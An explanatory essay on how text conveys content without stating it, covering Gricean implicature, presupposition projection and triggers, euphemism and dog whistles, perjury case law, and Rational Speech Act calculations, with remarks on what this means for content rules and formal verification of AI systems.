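# Implicature, euphemism and coded language: how text conveys content without stating it

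## What a text says and what it gets across

Implicature, euphemism and coded language are ways of conveying something in words without stating it. Linguists and philosophers study them mostly in pragmatics, the study of what people mean by their sentences in particular situations. (Semantics is the study of what the sentences themselves mean.) In a common example, Alan asks, "Are you going to Paul's party?" and Barb answers, "I have to work." Alan will conclude that Barb isn't going, although her sentence doesn't mention the party.

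Barb's answer is harmless, but people also make accusations and threats this way. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the British philosopher Paul Grice gives the example of someone who asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank. The other person replies that the friend is doing quite well, likes his colleagues, and hasn't been to prison yet. All of this may be true, but the listener still comes away with an accusation. It is unclear what the accusation is, since the speaker may be hinting that the friend is the sort to steal or that his colleagues are crooks.

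### Said, entailed, implicated

Here, "what is said" means the content fixed by a sentence's words and their reference in context, before anyone infers why the speaker uttered it. Identifying that content takes knowledge of the context as well as the language. Grice's example is "He is in the grip of a vice". Anyone who knows English can tell that it describes a male who either cannot shake off a bad habit or has part of his body caught in a tool. To know what the speaker said, a listener also needs to know who "he" is, when the speaker was talking and which kind of vice was meant. In Barb's case, these details are clear. "I" refers to Barb and the time is the evening of the party, so she said that Barb has to work that evening.

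An entailment of a sentence is something that must be true if the sentence is true. "Barb has to work" entails that somebody has to work and that Barb has an obligation. It does not entail that she will miss the party, because she might finish at nine and come afterwards, or Paul might have hired her to tend the bar there.

An implicature is what a speaker means or suggests by saying something else. Barb implicated that she is not going, and Alan works this out by assuming that her answer bears on his question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* points out that the same words would have produced a different implicature in answer to a different question. If Alan had asked what she was going to do today, he would have learned from "I have to work" that she was going to work, but nothing about Paul.

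The distinction also affects what people can blame Barb for. If she knows she has no work to do, she has lied. If she does have to work but intends to go to the party anyway, she has misled Alan without lying.

### Three tests

Theorists separate these kinds of content with a few tests, and the best known is cancellation. An implication is cancellable if the speaker can withdraw it without contradicting what was said. Barb could have added "But I might be able to leave early", and Alan would no longer have had grounds to count her out. She could not have added "but I don't have to work" without contradicting herself. Lecture notes from the University of Washington illustrate the test with the sentence "That appears red", which often suggests that the thing is not really red. If the suggestion were part of the meaning, "That appears red, and it is red" would be a contradiction, but it isn't,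 so the suggestion is neither said nor entailed.

Cancellation is close to deniability, the speaker's ability to reject a reading of their words with some plausibility, but a speaker can sometimes cancel an implication without being able to deny it plausibly. The man who made the remark about prison could add that he did not mean to suggest anything dishonest. This would be logically consistent with his remark, but few people would believe him. The plausibility of his denial depends on the audience and on what other reason he could have had for mentioning prison.

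Another test is whether an implication remains when the speaker negates the sentence or turns it into a question. "Paul has stopped smoking" entails that Paul does not smoke now, and the speaker takes for granted that he used to. "Paul hasn't stopped smoking" and "Has Paul stopped smoking?" lose the entailment, but the speaker still takes for granted that he used to smoke. Content that is still taken for granted under negation or in a question is called a presupposition. Barb's implicature fails this test, because "I don't have to work" gives Alan no reason to think she will stay away.

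Testing for presupposition with negation alone can mislead. *Presupposition* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) gives the example of "The pie is tasty" and "The pie isn't tasty", which both suggest that the speaker has tried the pie. That looks like a presupposition, but "Is the pie tasty?" suggests that the speaker hasn't tried it. This is the reason for the advice to try a sentence in several settings, including an "if" clause, before deciding. A presupposition also resists cancellation in a plain assertion, so "Paul has stopped smoking, but he never smoked" sounds like a mistake. Together, the two tests usually tell the three kinds of content apart. An entailment does not survive negation and the speaker cannot cancel it, a presupposition survives negation but the speaker cannot cancel it in a plain assertion, and an implicature does not survive negation but the speaker can cancel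 it.

The remaining test is whether the implicature survives rewording. If Barb had said "I've got to work" or "I'm obliged to work", Alan would still have concluded that she wasn't coming, because the implicature depends on what she said and hardly at all on how she worded it. Grice took this to be typical of conversational implicature, but he allowed for exceptions where the implicature depends on the manner of expression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which Harry asks what a bird's species is called in English, and Irene replies, "This is a widgeon." If she had said the same thing about the bird in German, she would not have told Harry the English word.

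Rewording is probably the most useful of the three tests for anyone who wants to regulate text, because it shows whether banning a word would remove the message. People can still convey a message that survives rewording by using other words, but if the message depends on one particular word, banning that word removes it, at least until people agree on a replacement.

### Six devices

The table sets out six ways of conveying content without stating it, including presupposition and implicature, which have already come up. In the simplest cases of irony, the speaker says one thing and means the opposite. A euphemism is a milder or vaguer expression that replaces a direct one for the same thing. A dog whistle gives most listeners an ordinary message but sends a different one to some listeners, or triggers it in them. The term is used mainly in politics, but the philosopher Jennifer Saul also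 gives an innocent example in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation and Philosophy of Language* (2018). While watching Bugs Bunny cartoons with her small son, she noticed references to old films that were meant for parents, since no child could be expected to know them. An in-group code consists of words, numbers or symbols whose special meaning is known mainly to members of a group.

| Device | Harmless example | Unstated content | What that content depends on |
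|---|---|---|---|
| Implicature | "I have to work", in answer to an invitation | The speaker is not coming | The situation: here, the question just asked |
| Presupposition | "Paul has stopped smoking" | Paul used to smoke | The words: "stopped" |
| Irony | A truck driver in a blizzard reports, "The weather's lovely" | The weather is terrible | The situation, and the listener's grasp of it |
| Euphemism | "Our neighbour passed away" | The neighbour died | The words, once the phrase is well established |
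| Dog whistle | A children's cartoon alludes to an old film | A joke for the parents | What the audience knows: the film |
| In-group code | A British station announcement asks for "Inspector Sands" | A fire alarm has gone off | What the audience knows: staff have learned the phrase |

The boundaries are not sharp. "Passed away" is so well established that "she passed away, but she didn't die" is a contradiction, so by the cancellation test the death is all but stated, and the phrase only softens the tone. The call for Inspector Sands is a code, but it also fits the definition of a dog whistle, since passengers hear an ordinary request for an inspector. A hospital announcement of "Code Pink", which in some hospitals means a missing baby, is a code but not a dog whistle, because visitors can tell that it is a code even if they don't know what it means.

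The last column matters most for moderation and AI. Someone who has only the text and a good knowledge of English can find the presupposition in "Paul has stopped smoking", but cannot tell whether "The weather's lovely" is a report or a complaint. In the original version of that example, the driver is speaking to a dispatcher in sunny Denver, who will expect him on time if she misses the irony. Even being on the platform doesn't help a passenger understand the station announcement if they have never learned the phrase.

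### Rules about words

A literal-content rule permits or forbids text based on its words or their literal meaning. A list of banned words is the simplest kind. A ban on false statements is more demanding, and American courts have had to decide how much such a ban covers.

In June 1966 Samuel Bronston, a film producer whose company was in bankruptcy proceedings, testified under oath about its assets. A lawyer asked whether he had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he said no. Asked whether he ever had, he replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." This was true, but Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and had drawn checks on it totaling more than $180,000. A jury convicted him of perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973) Chief Justice Warren Burger, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, reversed the conviction. He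 accepted that the answer implied Bronston had never had a personal account, and that a listener in casual conversation might reasonably draw that conclusion. But the federal perjury statute covers witnesses who state what they do not believe, and Congress had not made it a crime to imply it. The Court's reading of the statute contradicts the claim in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that witnesses cannot escape perjury by implicating a falsehood instead of saying it.

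The Court ruled similarly in March 2025. According to The Federal Docket's *Thompson v. United States* (2025), Patrick Thompson had borrowed $219,000 in three loans from a bank that later failed. He told representatives of the FDIC, the federal agency collecting the debt, that he had borrowed $110,000, the size of one of the loans. The relevant law forbids "any false statement" made to influence the agency. According to SCOTUSblog's *Thompson v. United States*, the nine justices agreed that the law does not cover statements that are misleading but not false, and they sent the case back to the lower court.

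Burger stopped at the literal content because a lawyer questioning a witness can notice an evasion and ask another question. He noted that the law of fraud also punishes false impressions built out of true statements, because there the speaker chooses and arranges what the victim hears. A leaflet or social media post is closer to the fraud case, because its author arranges everything and the reader cannot cross-examine the author. The argument for a literal rule in the courtroom therefore does not apply to published text without further support.

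Even people who consider only the literal content of an answer can disagree about what that content includes. The trial judge in Bronston's case gave the jury the example of a man who enters a store fifty times in a day and, when asked how many times he went in, answers five. The judge called this answer technically true. Burger doubted that, because the truth of an answer depends on the question it purports to answer. A Gricean could side with the judge, since a man who went in fifty times did go in five times, and "no more than five" is only an implicature.

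### Properties that a program can check

Computer scientists need something stricter than a statute. A formal property is a condition stated precisely enough that a proof or a program can settle whether an object meets it. For texts, let T be the set of all finite strings of characters. A formal property of texts is then a function

f : T → {yes, no}

whose definition leaves nothing to the judgement of whoever applies it. "Contains no word from list L" is such a function. "Contains no insult" is not, until somebody supplies an exact definition of an insult.

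A function that takes only a text as input gives the same output every time that text appears. But "I have to work" turns down an invitation in one conversation and describes the day's plans in another, so no function of those four words alone can label them a refusal in the first and not in the second. A designer can add the rest of the conversation to the input, which would resolve this example, but what a particular audience knows is harder to write down.

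Formal properties matter for AI because some researchers hope to prove that an AI system is safe, as engineers already do for certain kinds of software. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three parts. The first two are mathematical: a world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

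Without a world model, a verifier can check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, not what effects those outputs have. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a chatbot never gives "harmful" advice would take a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm can depend on many facts about the world. A veiled threat raises the same difficulty, since it works only on a reader who understands it, and the facts that make it a threat may be known only to the sender and that reader.

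Moderators write rules about wording, and engineers look for properties that a machine can verify, partly so that two people, or two programs, checking the same text will reach the same answer. What happens to these rules and properties when a text conveys the content that matters without stating it?

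## Conversational implicature

If readers get from the words to the unstated content by steps that somebody can write down, a moderator or a program might be able to follow the same steps. Grice proposed such steps in lectures at Harvard in 1967, and much of the later work in pragmatics either refines them or reacts against them.

Grice distinguished conversational implicature, which depends on the circumstances in which somebody speaks, from conventional implicature, which comes with the meaning of a word. Whatever the circumstances, someone who says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" suggests, by using "therefore," that bravery follows from being English.

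### The Cooperative Principle and the maxims

People in a conversation usually share some purpose, even if they are only chatting over a garden wall, and each expects the others to contribute what that purpose calls for at that point. Grice named this expectation the Cooperative Principle. Under it he put more specific maxims, in four categories that echo Kant's:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
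- Quality: try to say what is true, and don't say what you believe to be false or lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief and putting things in order.

Similar expectations apply outside conversation. If someone mending a car needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, not two or six. A helper in the kitchen shouldn't pass salt to someone who needs sugar, or a good book to someone mixing a cake. Grice hoped to show that following the maxims is rational for anyone who wants to exchange information or influence other people, but he admitted he wasn't certain he could.

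Speakers often break the maxims, and they do so in different ways. Someone who breaks a maxim quietly is likely to mislead. Others opt out openly, for example by saying that their lips are sealed. Sometimes a speaker can't follow one maxim without breaking another. A speaker can also flout a maxim, breaking it so blatantly that the hearer won't take it for an attempt to deceive. The hearer then has to reconcile the remark with the assumption that the speaker is still cooperating, and the implicature is the extra belief needed to do so. Grice explained irony this way, as a flouting of the maxim of Quality.

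### Working out the reference letter

In Grice's definition, someone who says *p* conversationally implicates *q* if three conditions hold:

1. There is a presumption that the speaker is following the maxims, or at least the Cooperative Principle.
2. Saying *p* would not fit that presumption unless the speaker believed *q*.
3. The speaker thinks that the hearer can work out condition 2, and expects the hearer to realise this.

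To work out an implicature, the hearer uses the meaning and reference of the words, Grice's maxims, the context and background knowledge. The speaker and hearer must both have access to all of this, and both must know or assume that they do. Hearers usually grasp an implicature intuitively, and Grice required only that an argument could replace the intuition.

His best-known example is a letter of reference. A teacher writes on behalf of a pupil who has applied for a philosophy job. The letter says that Mr. X's command of English is excellent and that he has attended tutorials regularly, and then it ends. A reader on the hiring committee could reason as follows:

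1. The letter contains two compliments and nothing about philosophy. This is far less information than a hiring committee needs, so the writer has broken the first maxim of Quantity.
2. He hasn't opted out of cooperating, because in that case he need not have written at all.
3. He isn't short of information, because X is his pupil. He also knows that the committee wants more than this.
4. He must therefore want to convey something that he is reluctant to write down.
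5. That makes sense only if he thinks X is no good at philosophy.
6. He knows that the committee can work this out, and he has done nothing to stop it. So he implicates that X is no good at philosophy.

Only the first half of step 1 comes from the text of the letter. The rest comes from knowing what the job is, who the writer is and what people normally put in a reference. If X had applied to be a proofreader, or if the writer had been his landlord, the same two sentences could have been a sincere recommendation. A program that receives only the letter has just two compliments as input. Adding the job advertisement and the writer's position would help, but somebody would first have to know which facts to add.

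### Relevance, quantity and ignorance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts common implicatures by how the implied content relates to what is said. Barb's "I have to work" is a relevance implicature, in which a speaker answers a question by stating something related to the answer. Grice gives the example of a driver who says he is out of petrol and is told that there is a garage round the corner. The reply would be irrelevant unless the speaker thought the garage might be open and have petrol to sell. In another example, A remarks that Smith doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days, and B replies that Smith has been paying a lot of visits to New York lately. B implies that Smith may have a girlfriend there.

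In a quantity implicature, a speaker implies that a stronger statement than the one they made is false. "Some of the students passed" is true if all of them passed, but hearers usually conclude that not all did. *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences* (2023) sets out the assumptions behind this inference: speakers generally try to be informative, this speaker knows all the results, and "all" would have been relevant and more informative. Linguists also call this a scalar implicature, because "some", "many", "most" and "all" form a scale from weakest to strongest, and using a weaker word suggests that the stronger ones don't apply.

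If the hearer doesn't assume that the speaker knows all the results, the same sentence has an ignorance implicature instead. In Grice's example, two people are planning a holiday in France, and one asks where a friend he wants to visit lives. The other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This is too vague for planning a route, so it breaks the first maxim of Quantity, but a more precise answer might have broken the maxim against saying things without adequate evidence. The speaker therefore implicates that he doesn't know which town the friend lives in.

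Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, tested whether hearers really switch between these two readings. Fifty participants read short stories. In one, Laura's company receives letters that almost always have checks inside. Laura has received three letters, and she says how many of them she has looked at and adds, "Some of the letters have checks inside." Participants then divided $100 in bets over how many of the three letters contained checks. When Laura had looked at all three, they bet much less on three than on two, so they had inferred "not all". When she had looked at only one or two, they no longer favoured two over three. Some participants doubted that Laura knew only what she had seen, so this comparison excludes trials in which their bets about her knowledge differed too much from what the story intended.

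The sentence with "some" was the same every time. A program could have predicted the change from the preceding sentence, where Laura said how many letters she had opened. In ordinary life speakers seldom say how much they have seen, so hearers have to judge it from what they know of the speaker.

### Objections to the schema

The most damaging objection is that the schema also produces implicatures that nobody draws. A hearer gets from "Some athletes smoke" to "not all athletes smoke" by noting that the speaker could have made the stronger statement with "all", didn't, and so must not believe it. But "Several athletes smoke" and "13% of athletes smoke" are stronger statements too, and people who say "some" are hardly ever denying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Implicature* points out another stronger statement, "Some but not all athletes smoke". If the hearer concludes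 that this is false, and some athletes do smoke, then all athletes must smoke, so the same reasoning produces both "not all" and "all".

Linguists call this the symmetry problem, because the maxim of Quantity supports denying "all" and denying "some but not all" equally. The usual reply is that hearers consider "all", a single common word like "some", but not the longer phrase "some but not all". This removes the contradiction but doesn't explain why "several", also a single common word, doesn't behave like "all". The philosopher Wayne Davis, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, concludes that the link between "some" and "not all" is a custom that people learn along with the language. If he is right, the schema explains why the custom makes sense but could not have predicted it.

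A related complaint is that the schema gives no reason to choose "not all" over "I don't know whether all". Goodman and Stuhlmüller's experiment partly answers this, since their participants made that choice by considering what Laura had seen.

Critics also object to condition 2, which says that the remark must require the speaker to believe *q*, because usually several beliefs would explain the remark. If a commentator says "Iraq was Bush's Vietnam", she may mean that the United States lost, or that it went to war for equally misguided reasons. Grice accepted that the list of possible explanations may be open-ended, and that the implicature is then indeterminate. The encyclopedia argues that this gives up condition 2. One repair changes "must believe" to "is likely to believe", so that the hearer looks for the best explanation of the remark and accepts that it may be wrong. Davis objects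 to this too, because a speaker may mean something that the available evidence makes no more likely than the alternatives.

Indeterminacy makes rules against implied content harder to enforce. The committee may think the reference letter implies that X is a bad philosopher, but the teacher could reply that he meant only that X was too shy for him to judge, or that his university discourages comments on ability. To punish an implied insult, a moderator has to say what the insult was, and the author can then propose a milder meaning that fits the words just as well.

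The remaining objection is that people implicate things when nobody is cooperating. Suppose a prosecutor asks a defendant whether he was in the bank on the day of the robbery, and the defendant answers, "I took my mother to the hospital that day." He implicates that he was not in the bank, although the prosecutor would be foolish to presume he is being helpful. People also use irony and understatement in diaries they expect no one to read.

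Defenders of Grice can point out that he allowed people to cooperate while having different ultimate aims. In his example, two people may repair a car together although each intends to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. Similarly, the defendant may want to deceive the jury, but he still wants it to understand what he means, so he relies on it to expect a relevant answer. This reply covers lying and threatening reasonably well, since both fail if the hearer doesn't understand what is meant, but it doesn't cover the diary. Davis instead treats cooperation as one of many human tendencies that hearers know about. Hearers also know that defendants dodge questions, and they use that knowledge when it fits better.

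Despite these objections, the schema is still a reasonable way to justify an interpretation that somebody already has. It works much less well for finding interpretations, because a program that applied it to every stronger statement an author might have made would report many accusations that nobody intended.

### What the rival theories change

Neo-Gricean theories keep Grice's general approach but use fewer principles. The linguist Laurence Horn replaces Quantity, Relation and Manner with two: say as much as you can, and say no more than you must. The first explains why "He entered a house" suggests that the house wasn't his own, since otherwise the speaker would have said so. The second explains why "He broke a finger" suggests that the finger was his own, since the speaker can leave the obvious unsaid. But the two sentences have the same form, and critics ask how the hearer knows which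 principle to apply. Stephen Levinson generally gives priority to the first principle and Yan Huang to the second.

Relevance theory, developed by Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, uses a single principle. In their technical sense, a remark is more relevant the more it improves the hearer's knowledge and the less effort it takes to process. If a doctor says "You have the flu", that is more relevant than "You are ill", which tells the patient less. It is also more relevant than "You have the flu or 29 is the square root of 843", which tells the patient just as much but takes more effort to process. Hearers try the easiest interpretations first and stop when they reach one that is relevant enough. The theory allows for speakers' own preferences, so it doesn't require them to be fully helpful. Its weakness is that nobody has a unit for mental effort or a way to count improvements in knowledge.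 *Conversational Implicatures* (2025) has since tried to model the theory with probabilities.

The grammatical account makes a bigger change, because it moves some implicatures into the sentence itself. Gennaro Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector argue that a sentence can contain an unpronounced operator that means roughly "only". Linguists write it as *exh*, for "exhaustive". In a simplified form, its meaning is

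exh(A) = A is true, and every listed alternative that is stronger than A is false.

If A is "some students passed" and the list of alternatives contains only "all students passed", the result is "some students passed and not all did". If the question is who came, A is "Mary came" and the list contains "Mary and Peter came", the result is that Mary came and Peter didn't. A program can compute both results once it has the sentence, the list and the position of the operator. These are quantity implicatures, the only kind discussed so far that the account makes computable from the sentence. The account can't derive Barb's refusal or the garage being open, since neither denies a stronger version of the sentence. Someone could derive the reference letter's implicature by adding "and he is good at philosophy" to the list, but they would add it because they knew what job X had applied for.

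Evidence for the operator comes from sentences in which an implicature seems to arise inside a larger statement. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016), discuss the sentence "Exactly one letter is connected with some of its circles", which describes a diagram. Some people take it to mean that exactly one letter is connected with some *but not all* of its circles. Standard Gricean reasoning cannot produce that reading because it starts from the meaning of the whole sentence, but the reading follows easily if the operator applies directly to "some". However, Goodman and Frank report that a probabilistic model in which hearers are unsure of the meanings of words also fits the data well.

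The operator is optional, and the words don't show whether it is there. Laura's "some" means "not all" if she has opened every letter, but not if she has opened only two. The inference is also stronger for some words than for others. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this difference to test language models, and notes that "warm" only weakly suggests "not hot". The grammatical account therefore gives a program a short list of possible readings, but the program needs context to choose between them. The account also matters for rules against false statements because, with the operator, "Some students passed" is false if all of them did. A speaker who knew that all of them had passed and intended this reading would have said something false, whereas Grice would call the statement merely misleading.

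### The Rational Speech Act model

To quantify how much context matters in deciding between readings, Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, turned Grice's view of talk as rational action into a calculation, which became the basis of the Rational Speech Act model. A hearer imagines a speaker who chooses words to inform a listener who takes everything literally. The hearer then asks in which situation such a speaker would most probably have said those words.

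Let P(w) be the hearer's prior, which is the probability they give to a possible world w before anyone speaks. In the 2016 version by Goodman and Frank, the model has three steps:

Literal hearer: L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if the utterance u is true in w, and 0 otherwise

Speaker: S(u | w) ∝ L₀(w | u)^α

Hearer: L(w | u) ∝ P(w) × S(u | w)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and dividing by the total at each step makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number α measures how rational the speaker is. At α = 1, the speaker chooses each utterance in proportion to the probability that the literal hearer would give to the true world after hearing it. As α grows, the speaker chooses the best utterance more reliably.

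Suppose we know that some students in a class passed an exam, but not whether all of the students did. There are two possible worlds, "all" and "not all". The speaker can say "some", which is true in both, or "all", which is true only in the first. Each world has a prior probability of 0.5, and α is 1.

A literal hearer of "some" learns nothing and stays at 0.5 for each world. A literal hearer of "all" becomes certain that everyone passed. In the "all" world, then, "some" has a weight of 0.5 and "all" has a weight of 1, so the speaker says "some" with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 1/3. In the "not all" world, "all" would be false, so the speaker always says "some". The actual hearer multiplies each of these probabilities by the prior:

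L(not all | "some") = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 3/4

The hearer started at 1/2 and moved to 3/4. Another hearer might know that this class nearly always passes and have a prior of 0.9 on "all". The table shows the same steps for both hearers.

| Step | Prior on "all" of 0.5 | Prior on "all" of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Literal hearer's belief in "all" after hearing "some" | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the speaker says "some" if all passed | 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.33 | 0.9 / 1.9 = 0.47 |
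| Chance that the speaker says "some" if not all passed | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of "not all" (prior × chance) | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Weight of "all" (prior × chance) | 0.5 × 0.33 = 0.17 | 0.9 × 0.47 = 0.43 |
| Hearer's final belief in "not all" | 0.5 / 0.67 = 0.75 | 0.1 / 0.53 = 0.19 |

The high prior weakens the implicature in two ways. It makes "not all" unlikely to begin with, and it makes a speaker more likely to say "some" when everyone has passed, because even a literal hearer would guess that they had. The original 2012 model leaves out this second effect and gives 0.25 with the same prior. With two worlds, two utterances and α = 1, a hearer whose prior on "all" is p ends up with a belief of 1 − p² in "not all". Hearers with a prior above about 0.71 therefore still think everyone probably passed.

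So the same words imply different things to hearers with different priors. Both hearers know English and reason in the same way about the same speaker, but one is fairly confident that somebody failed and the other thinks it unlikely. The implicature therefore cannot be computed from the sentence alone.

However, the second hearer did pick up the implicature. Their belief in "not all" rose from 0.10 to 0.19, so they took "some" as evidence that somebody failed. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, allow for this case by comparing the hearer's final belief with the belief that the literal meaning alone would have produced. By their definition, an utterance can implicate that something is false even if the hearer still thinks it is probably true.

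Scontras and colleagues also show how the speaker's rule corresponds to Grice's maxims. A speaker avoids false utterances (Quality), prefers informative ones (Quantity) and, if the modeller assigns each utterance a penalty, prefers those with lower penalties (Manner). The basic model has no counterpart to Relation. Goodman and Frank add one by rewarding the speaker only for information about a particular topic, which the modeller has to supply. To derive Barb's refusal, the modeller would also have to include worlds with and without Barb at the party and a belief about how work interferes with parties.

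The symmetry problem appears in the model when the speaker has "some but not all" as a third option. With equal priors again and no penalty for the longer phrase, the speaker says "some" with probability 1/3 in either world, so the hearer's belief in "not all" stays at 1/2 and the implicature disappears. If a penalty halves the longer phrase's weight, the speaker says "some" half the time when not all have passed, and the belief rises to 0.6. The model's prediction therefore depends on which alternatives the modeler lists and how much each is penalized.

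Modellers have usually written these lists of alternatives by hand for each experiment. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression*, had language models propose the alternatives instead. The language models did this well, but were less good at evaluating the alternatives when the task called for theoretical rather than intuitive judgements.

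### How much do priors matter to real hearers?

The model did well in its first tests. Frank and Goodman showed people sets of three objects that differed in features such as shape and colour, and asked them to bet on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". To measure priors, they asked other participants to bet on the object when the speaker had used a word those participants didn't know. The model's predictions correlated with the first group's bets at 0.99, or at 0.87 without the easy cases where it predicted a bet of 0 or 100.

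Strong priors were harder for the basic model to handle. In *Wonky worlds*, Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015) asked participants to imagine, for example, that someone throws fifteen marbles into a pool. Nearly everyone expects all or almost all of them to sink. Other participants also read that a witness had said, "Some of the marbles sank." The basic model predicts that the implicature fades as the prior probability of "all" approaches 1, but most people still inferred that not all the marbles had sunk. The prior shifted their answers in the direction the model predicted, but by far less than it predicted.

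Degen and colleagues suggest that hearers respond to such an odd remark by revising their view of the situation, supposing, for example, that the marbles are hollow. In their revised model, the hearer considers whether the situation is abnormal and, if so, replaces the usual prior with an even one. This revision cut the mean squared error in predicting the number of marbles from 14.53 to 2.15. When the researchers asked another group whether the marbles were normal, the answers closely matched the revised model's predictions. In the exam example, the hearer with a prior of 0.9 would begin to suspect that the class was unusual and would move from 0.19 towards 0.75.

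*Exhaustivity and anti-exhaustivity in the RSA framework* (Cremers, Wilcox and Spector, 2022) identifies a more fundamental problem with the basic model. Suppose Peter nearly always accompanies Mary, and someone asks which people in a group that includes them both came to a show. The model predicts that the answer "Mary did" can make the hearer *more* confident that Peter came than their habits alone would justify. Because the short answer already suggests that he came, a speaker who knew that he had stayed at home would have had good reason to add "but not Peter". Cremers and colleagues found no sign that people interpret answers this way, although priors did affect what speakers chose to say. The models that fitted best included a grammatical mechanism like *exh*.

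These results narrow the gap between 0.75 and 0.19 for "some", but the inference still depends on context. Goodman and Stuhlmüller's participants stopped inferring "not all" altogether when they thought that Laura hadn't seen every letter. For this word, hearers' beliefs about the speaker seem to matter more than their beliefs about marbles or exams. Hearers can also fall back on the familiar inference from "some" to "not all", whereas the reference letter offers nothing similar. A reader who doesn't know what references normally contain will probably take the two compliments at face value.

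### Two legal answers

In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a literally true but misleading answer is not perjury, judging the answer by its words rather than by what people took from it. When asked about Swiss bank accounts, Bronston mentioned only his company's. In Grice's terms, his answer implicated that he had never had a personal account, because a cooperative witness who had held one would have mentioned it. Bronston was the sort of uncooperative speaker that Grice's critics have in mind, and the Court in effect told lawyers not to presume that a witness is cooperating.

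US advertising law judges the net impression that an advertisement leaves on consumers, so an advertiser can break the law with statements that are all true. Suppose a drink labeled "Made with real fruit juice" contains one percent juice. The label is true, but if a survey shows that many shoppers think the drink is mostly juice, the survey is evidence that the label misleads them, and the seller can't defend the label by pointing to its exact wording.

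Because the survey directly measures what people concluded, the court does not have to apply Grice's schema or guess anyone's priors. The survey also offers a practical way to handle indeterminacy. If shoppers form several beliefs, the survey can measure how common each one is, and the court can decide whether enough shoppers hold a false one.

The two standards require different evidence. A court applying *Bronston* needs the question, the answer and the facts about the bank accounts. To measure a net impression, it needs a survey of people who resemble the advertisement's audience, because other readers might interpret the advertisement differently. Nutritionists, for example, might read the juice label and expect one percent.

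## Presupposition

The committee could read the teacher's letter as a bad reference only because it knew what references normally contain. A presupposed accusation needs less background knowledge because particular words signal it. If someone says that a club's treasurer has stopped taking bribes, anyone who knows English can tell from "stopped" that the speaker thinks he used to take them.

The presupposition about the bribes survives negation and questions, as the one about Paul's smoking did. Linguists call this survival projection.

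### Projection

"It was the treasurer who stole the money" entails that the treasurer broke the law, and presupposes that somebody stole the money. Only the presupposition survives in these variants:

- Negation: "It wasn't the treasurer who stole the money."
- Question: "Was it the treasurer who stole the money?"
- Conditional: "If it was the treasurer who stole the money, he'll have to resign."

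None of the three commits the speaker to the treasurer's guilt, but they all take a theft for granted.

Projection sometimes fails, and theorists have spent decades trying to predict when. "If somebody stole the money, it was the treasurer who stole it" doesn't presuppose a theft, although it contains nearly the same words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an account by the linguist Irene Heim that covers both cases. Let C be the set of possible worlds that the people in a conversation haven't yet ruled out. Accepting a sentence S shrinks C by these rules:

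C + S = the worlds in C where S is true, but only if S's presuppositions hold in every world in C; otherwise undefined

C + not-S = C − (C + S)

C + (A and B) = (C + A) + B

"If A, then B" is treated as "not (A and not-B)".

Suppose the context C contains three worlds. The treasurer stole the money in w₁, the secretary stole it in w₂, and nobody stole it in w₃. If S is "It was the treasurer who stole the money", C + S is undefined because there is no theft in w₃. The negation of S is also undefined, because computing it requires C + S. Both sentences therefore need a context without w₃. The conditional "If somebody stole the money, it was the treasurer who stole it" doesn't, because its first clause sets w₃ aside before S is added. The conditional rules out only w₂, so it leaves open that nobody stole the money.

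### Triggers

Linguists call the words and constructions that carry presuppositions triggers. The table gives some of the main ones.

| Trigger | Example | Presupposition |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description | "The theft upset everyone" | There was a theft |
| "Stop", "continue" | "The treasurer has stopped taking bribes" | He used to take bribes |
| "Again" | "The treasurer has lied again" | He has lied before |
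| "Know", "regret" | "The members know that the treasurer lied" | He lied |
| Cleft ("It was X who…") | "It was the treasurer who stole the money" | Somebody stole it |
| Clause with "after" or "since" | "He resigned after the auditors found the forged receipts" | The auditors found forged receipts |

The encyclopedia gives a longer list, which it calls a small sample. A trigger doesn't always produce its presupposition. "Vader didn't know that Luke was alive" takes it for granted that Luke was alive. But when an American general told Reuters in 2008, "I don't know that Mullah Omar is alive", he was leaving the question open. He added that he didn't know if the Taliban leader was dead either. If everyone had already agreed that Omar was alive, the general would have known it too.

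Sometimes only general knowledge shows what a speaker is presupposing. "If Theo is a scuba diver, he will bring his wet suit" suggests that Theo has a wet suit if he dives. "If Theo is in a generous mood, he will bring his wet suit" has the same form and the same trigger, "his wet suit", but suggests that he has one whatever his mood, since being generous doesn't affect whether someone owns a wet suit.

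### Entailment and conventional implicature

A plain statement usually entails what it presupposes. "The treasurer has stopped taking bribes," for example, can't be true if the treasurer never took any. Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence with a false presupposition is itself false, as Bertrand Russell's approach suggests, or neither true nor false, as Peter Strawson's does. This could matter for a rule against false statements, since the sentence would not break it on Strawson's view. The question "Has the treasurer stopped taking bribes?" doesn't break the rule on either view because it states nothing, even though it conveys the same accusation.

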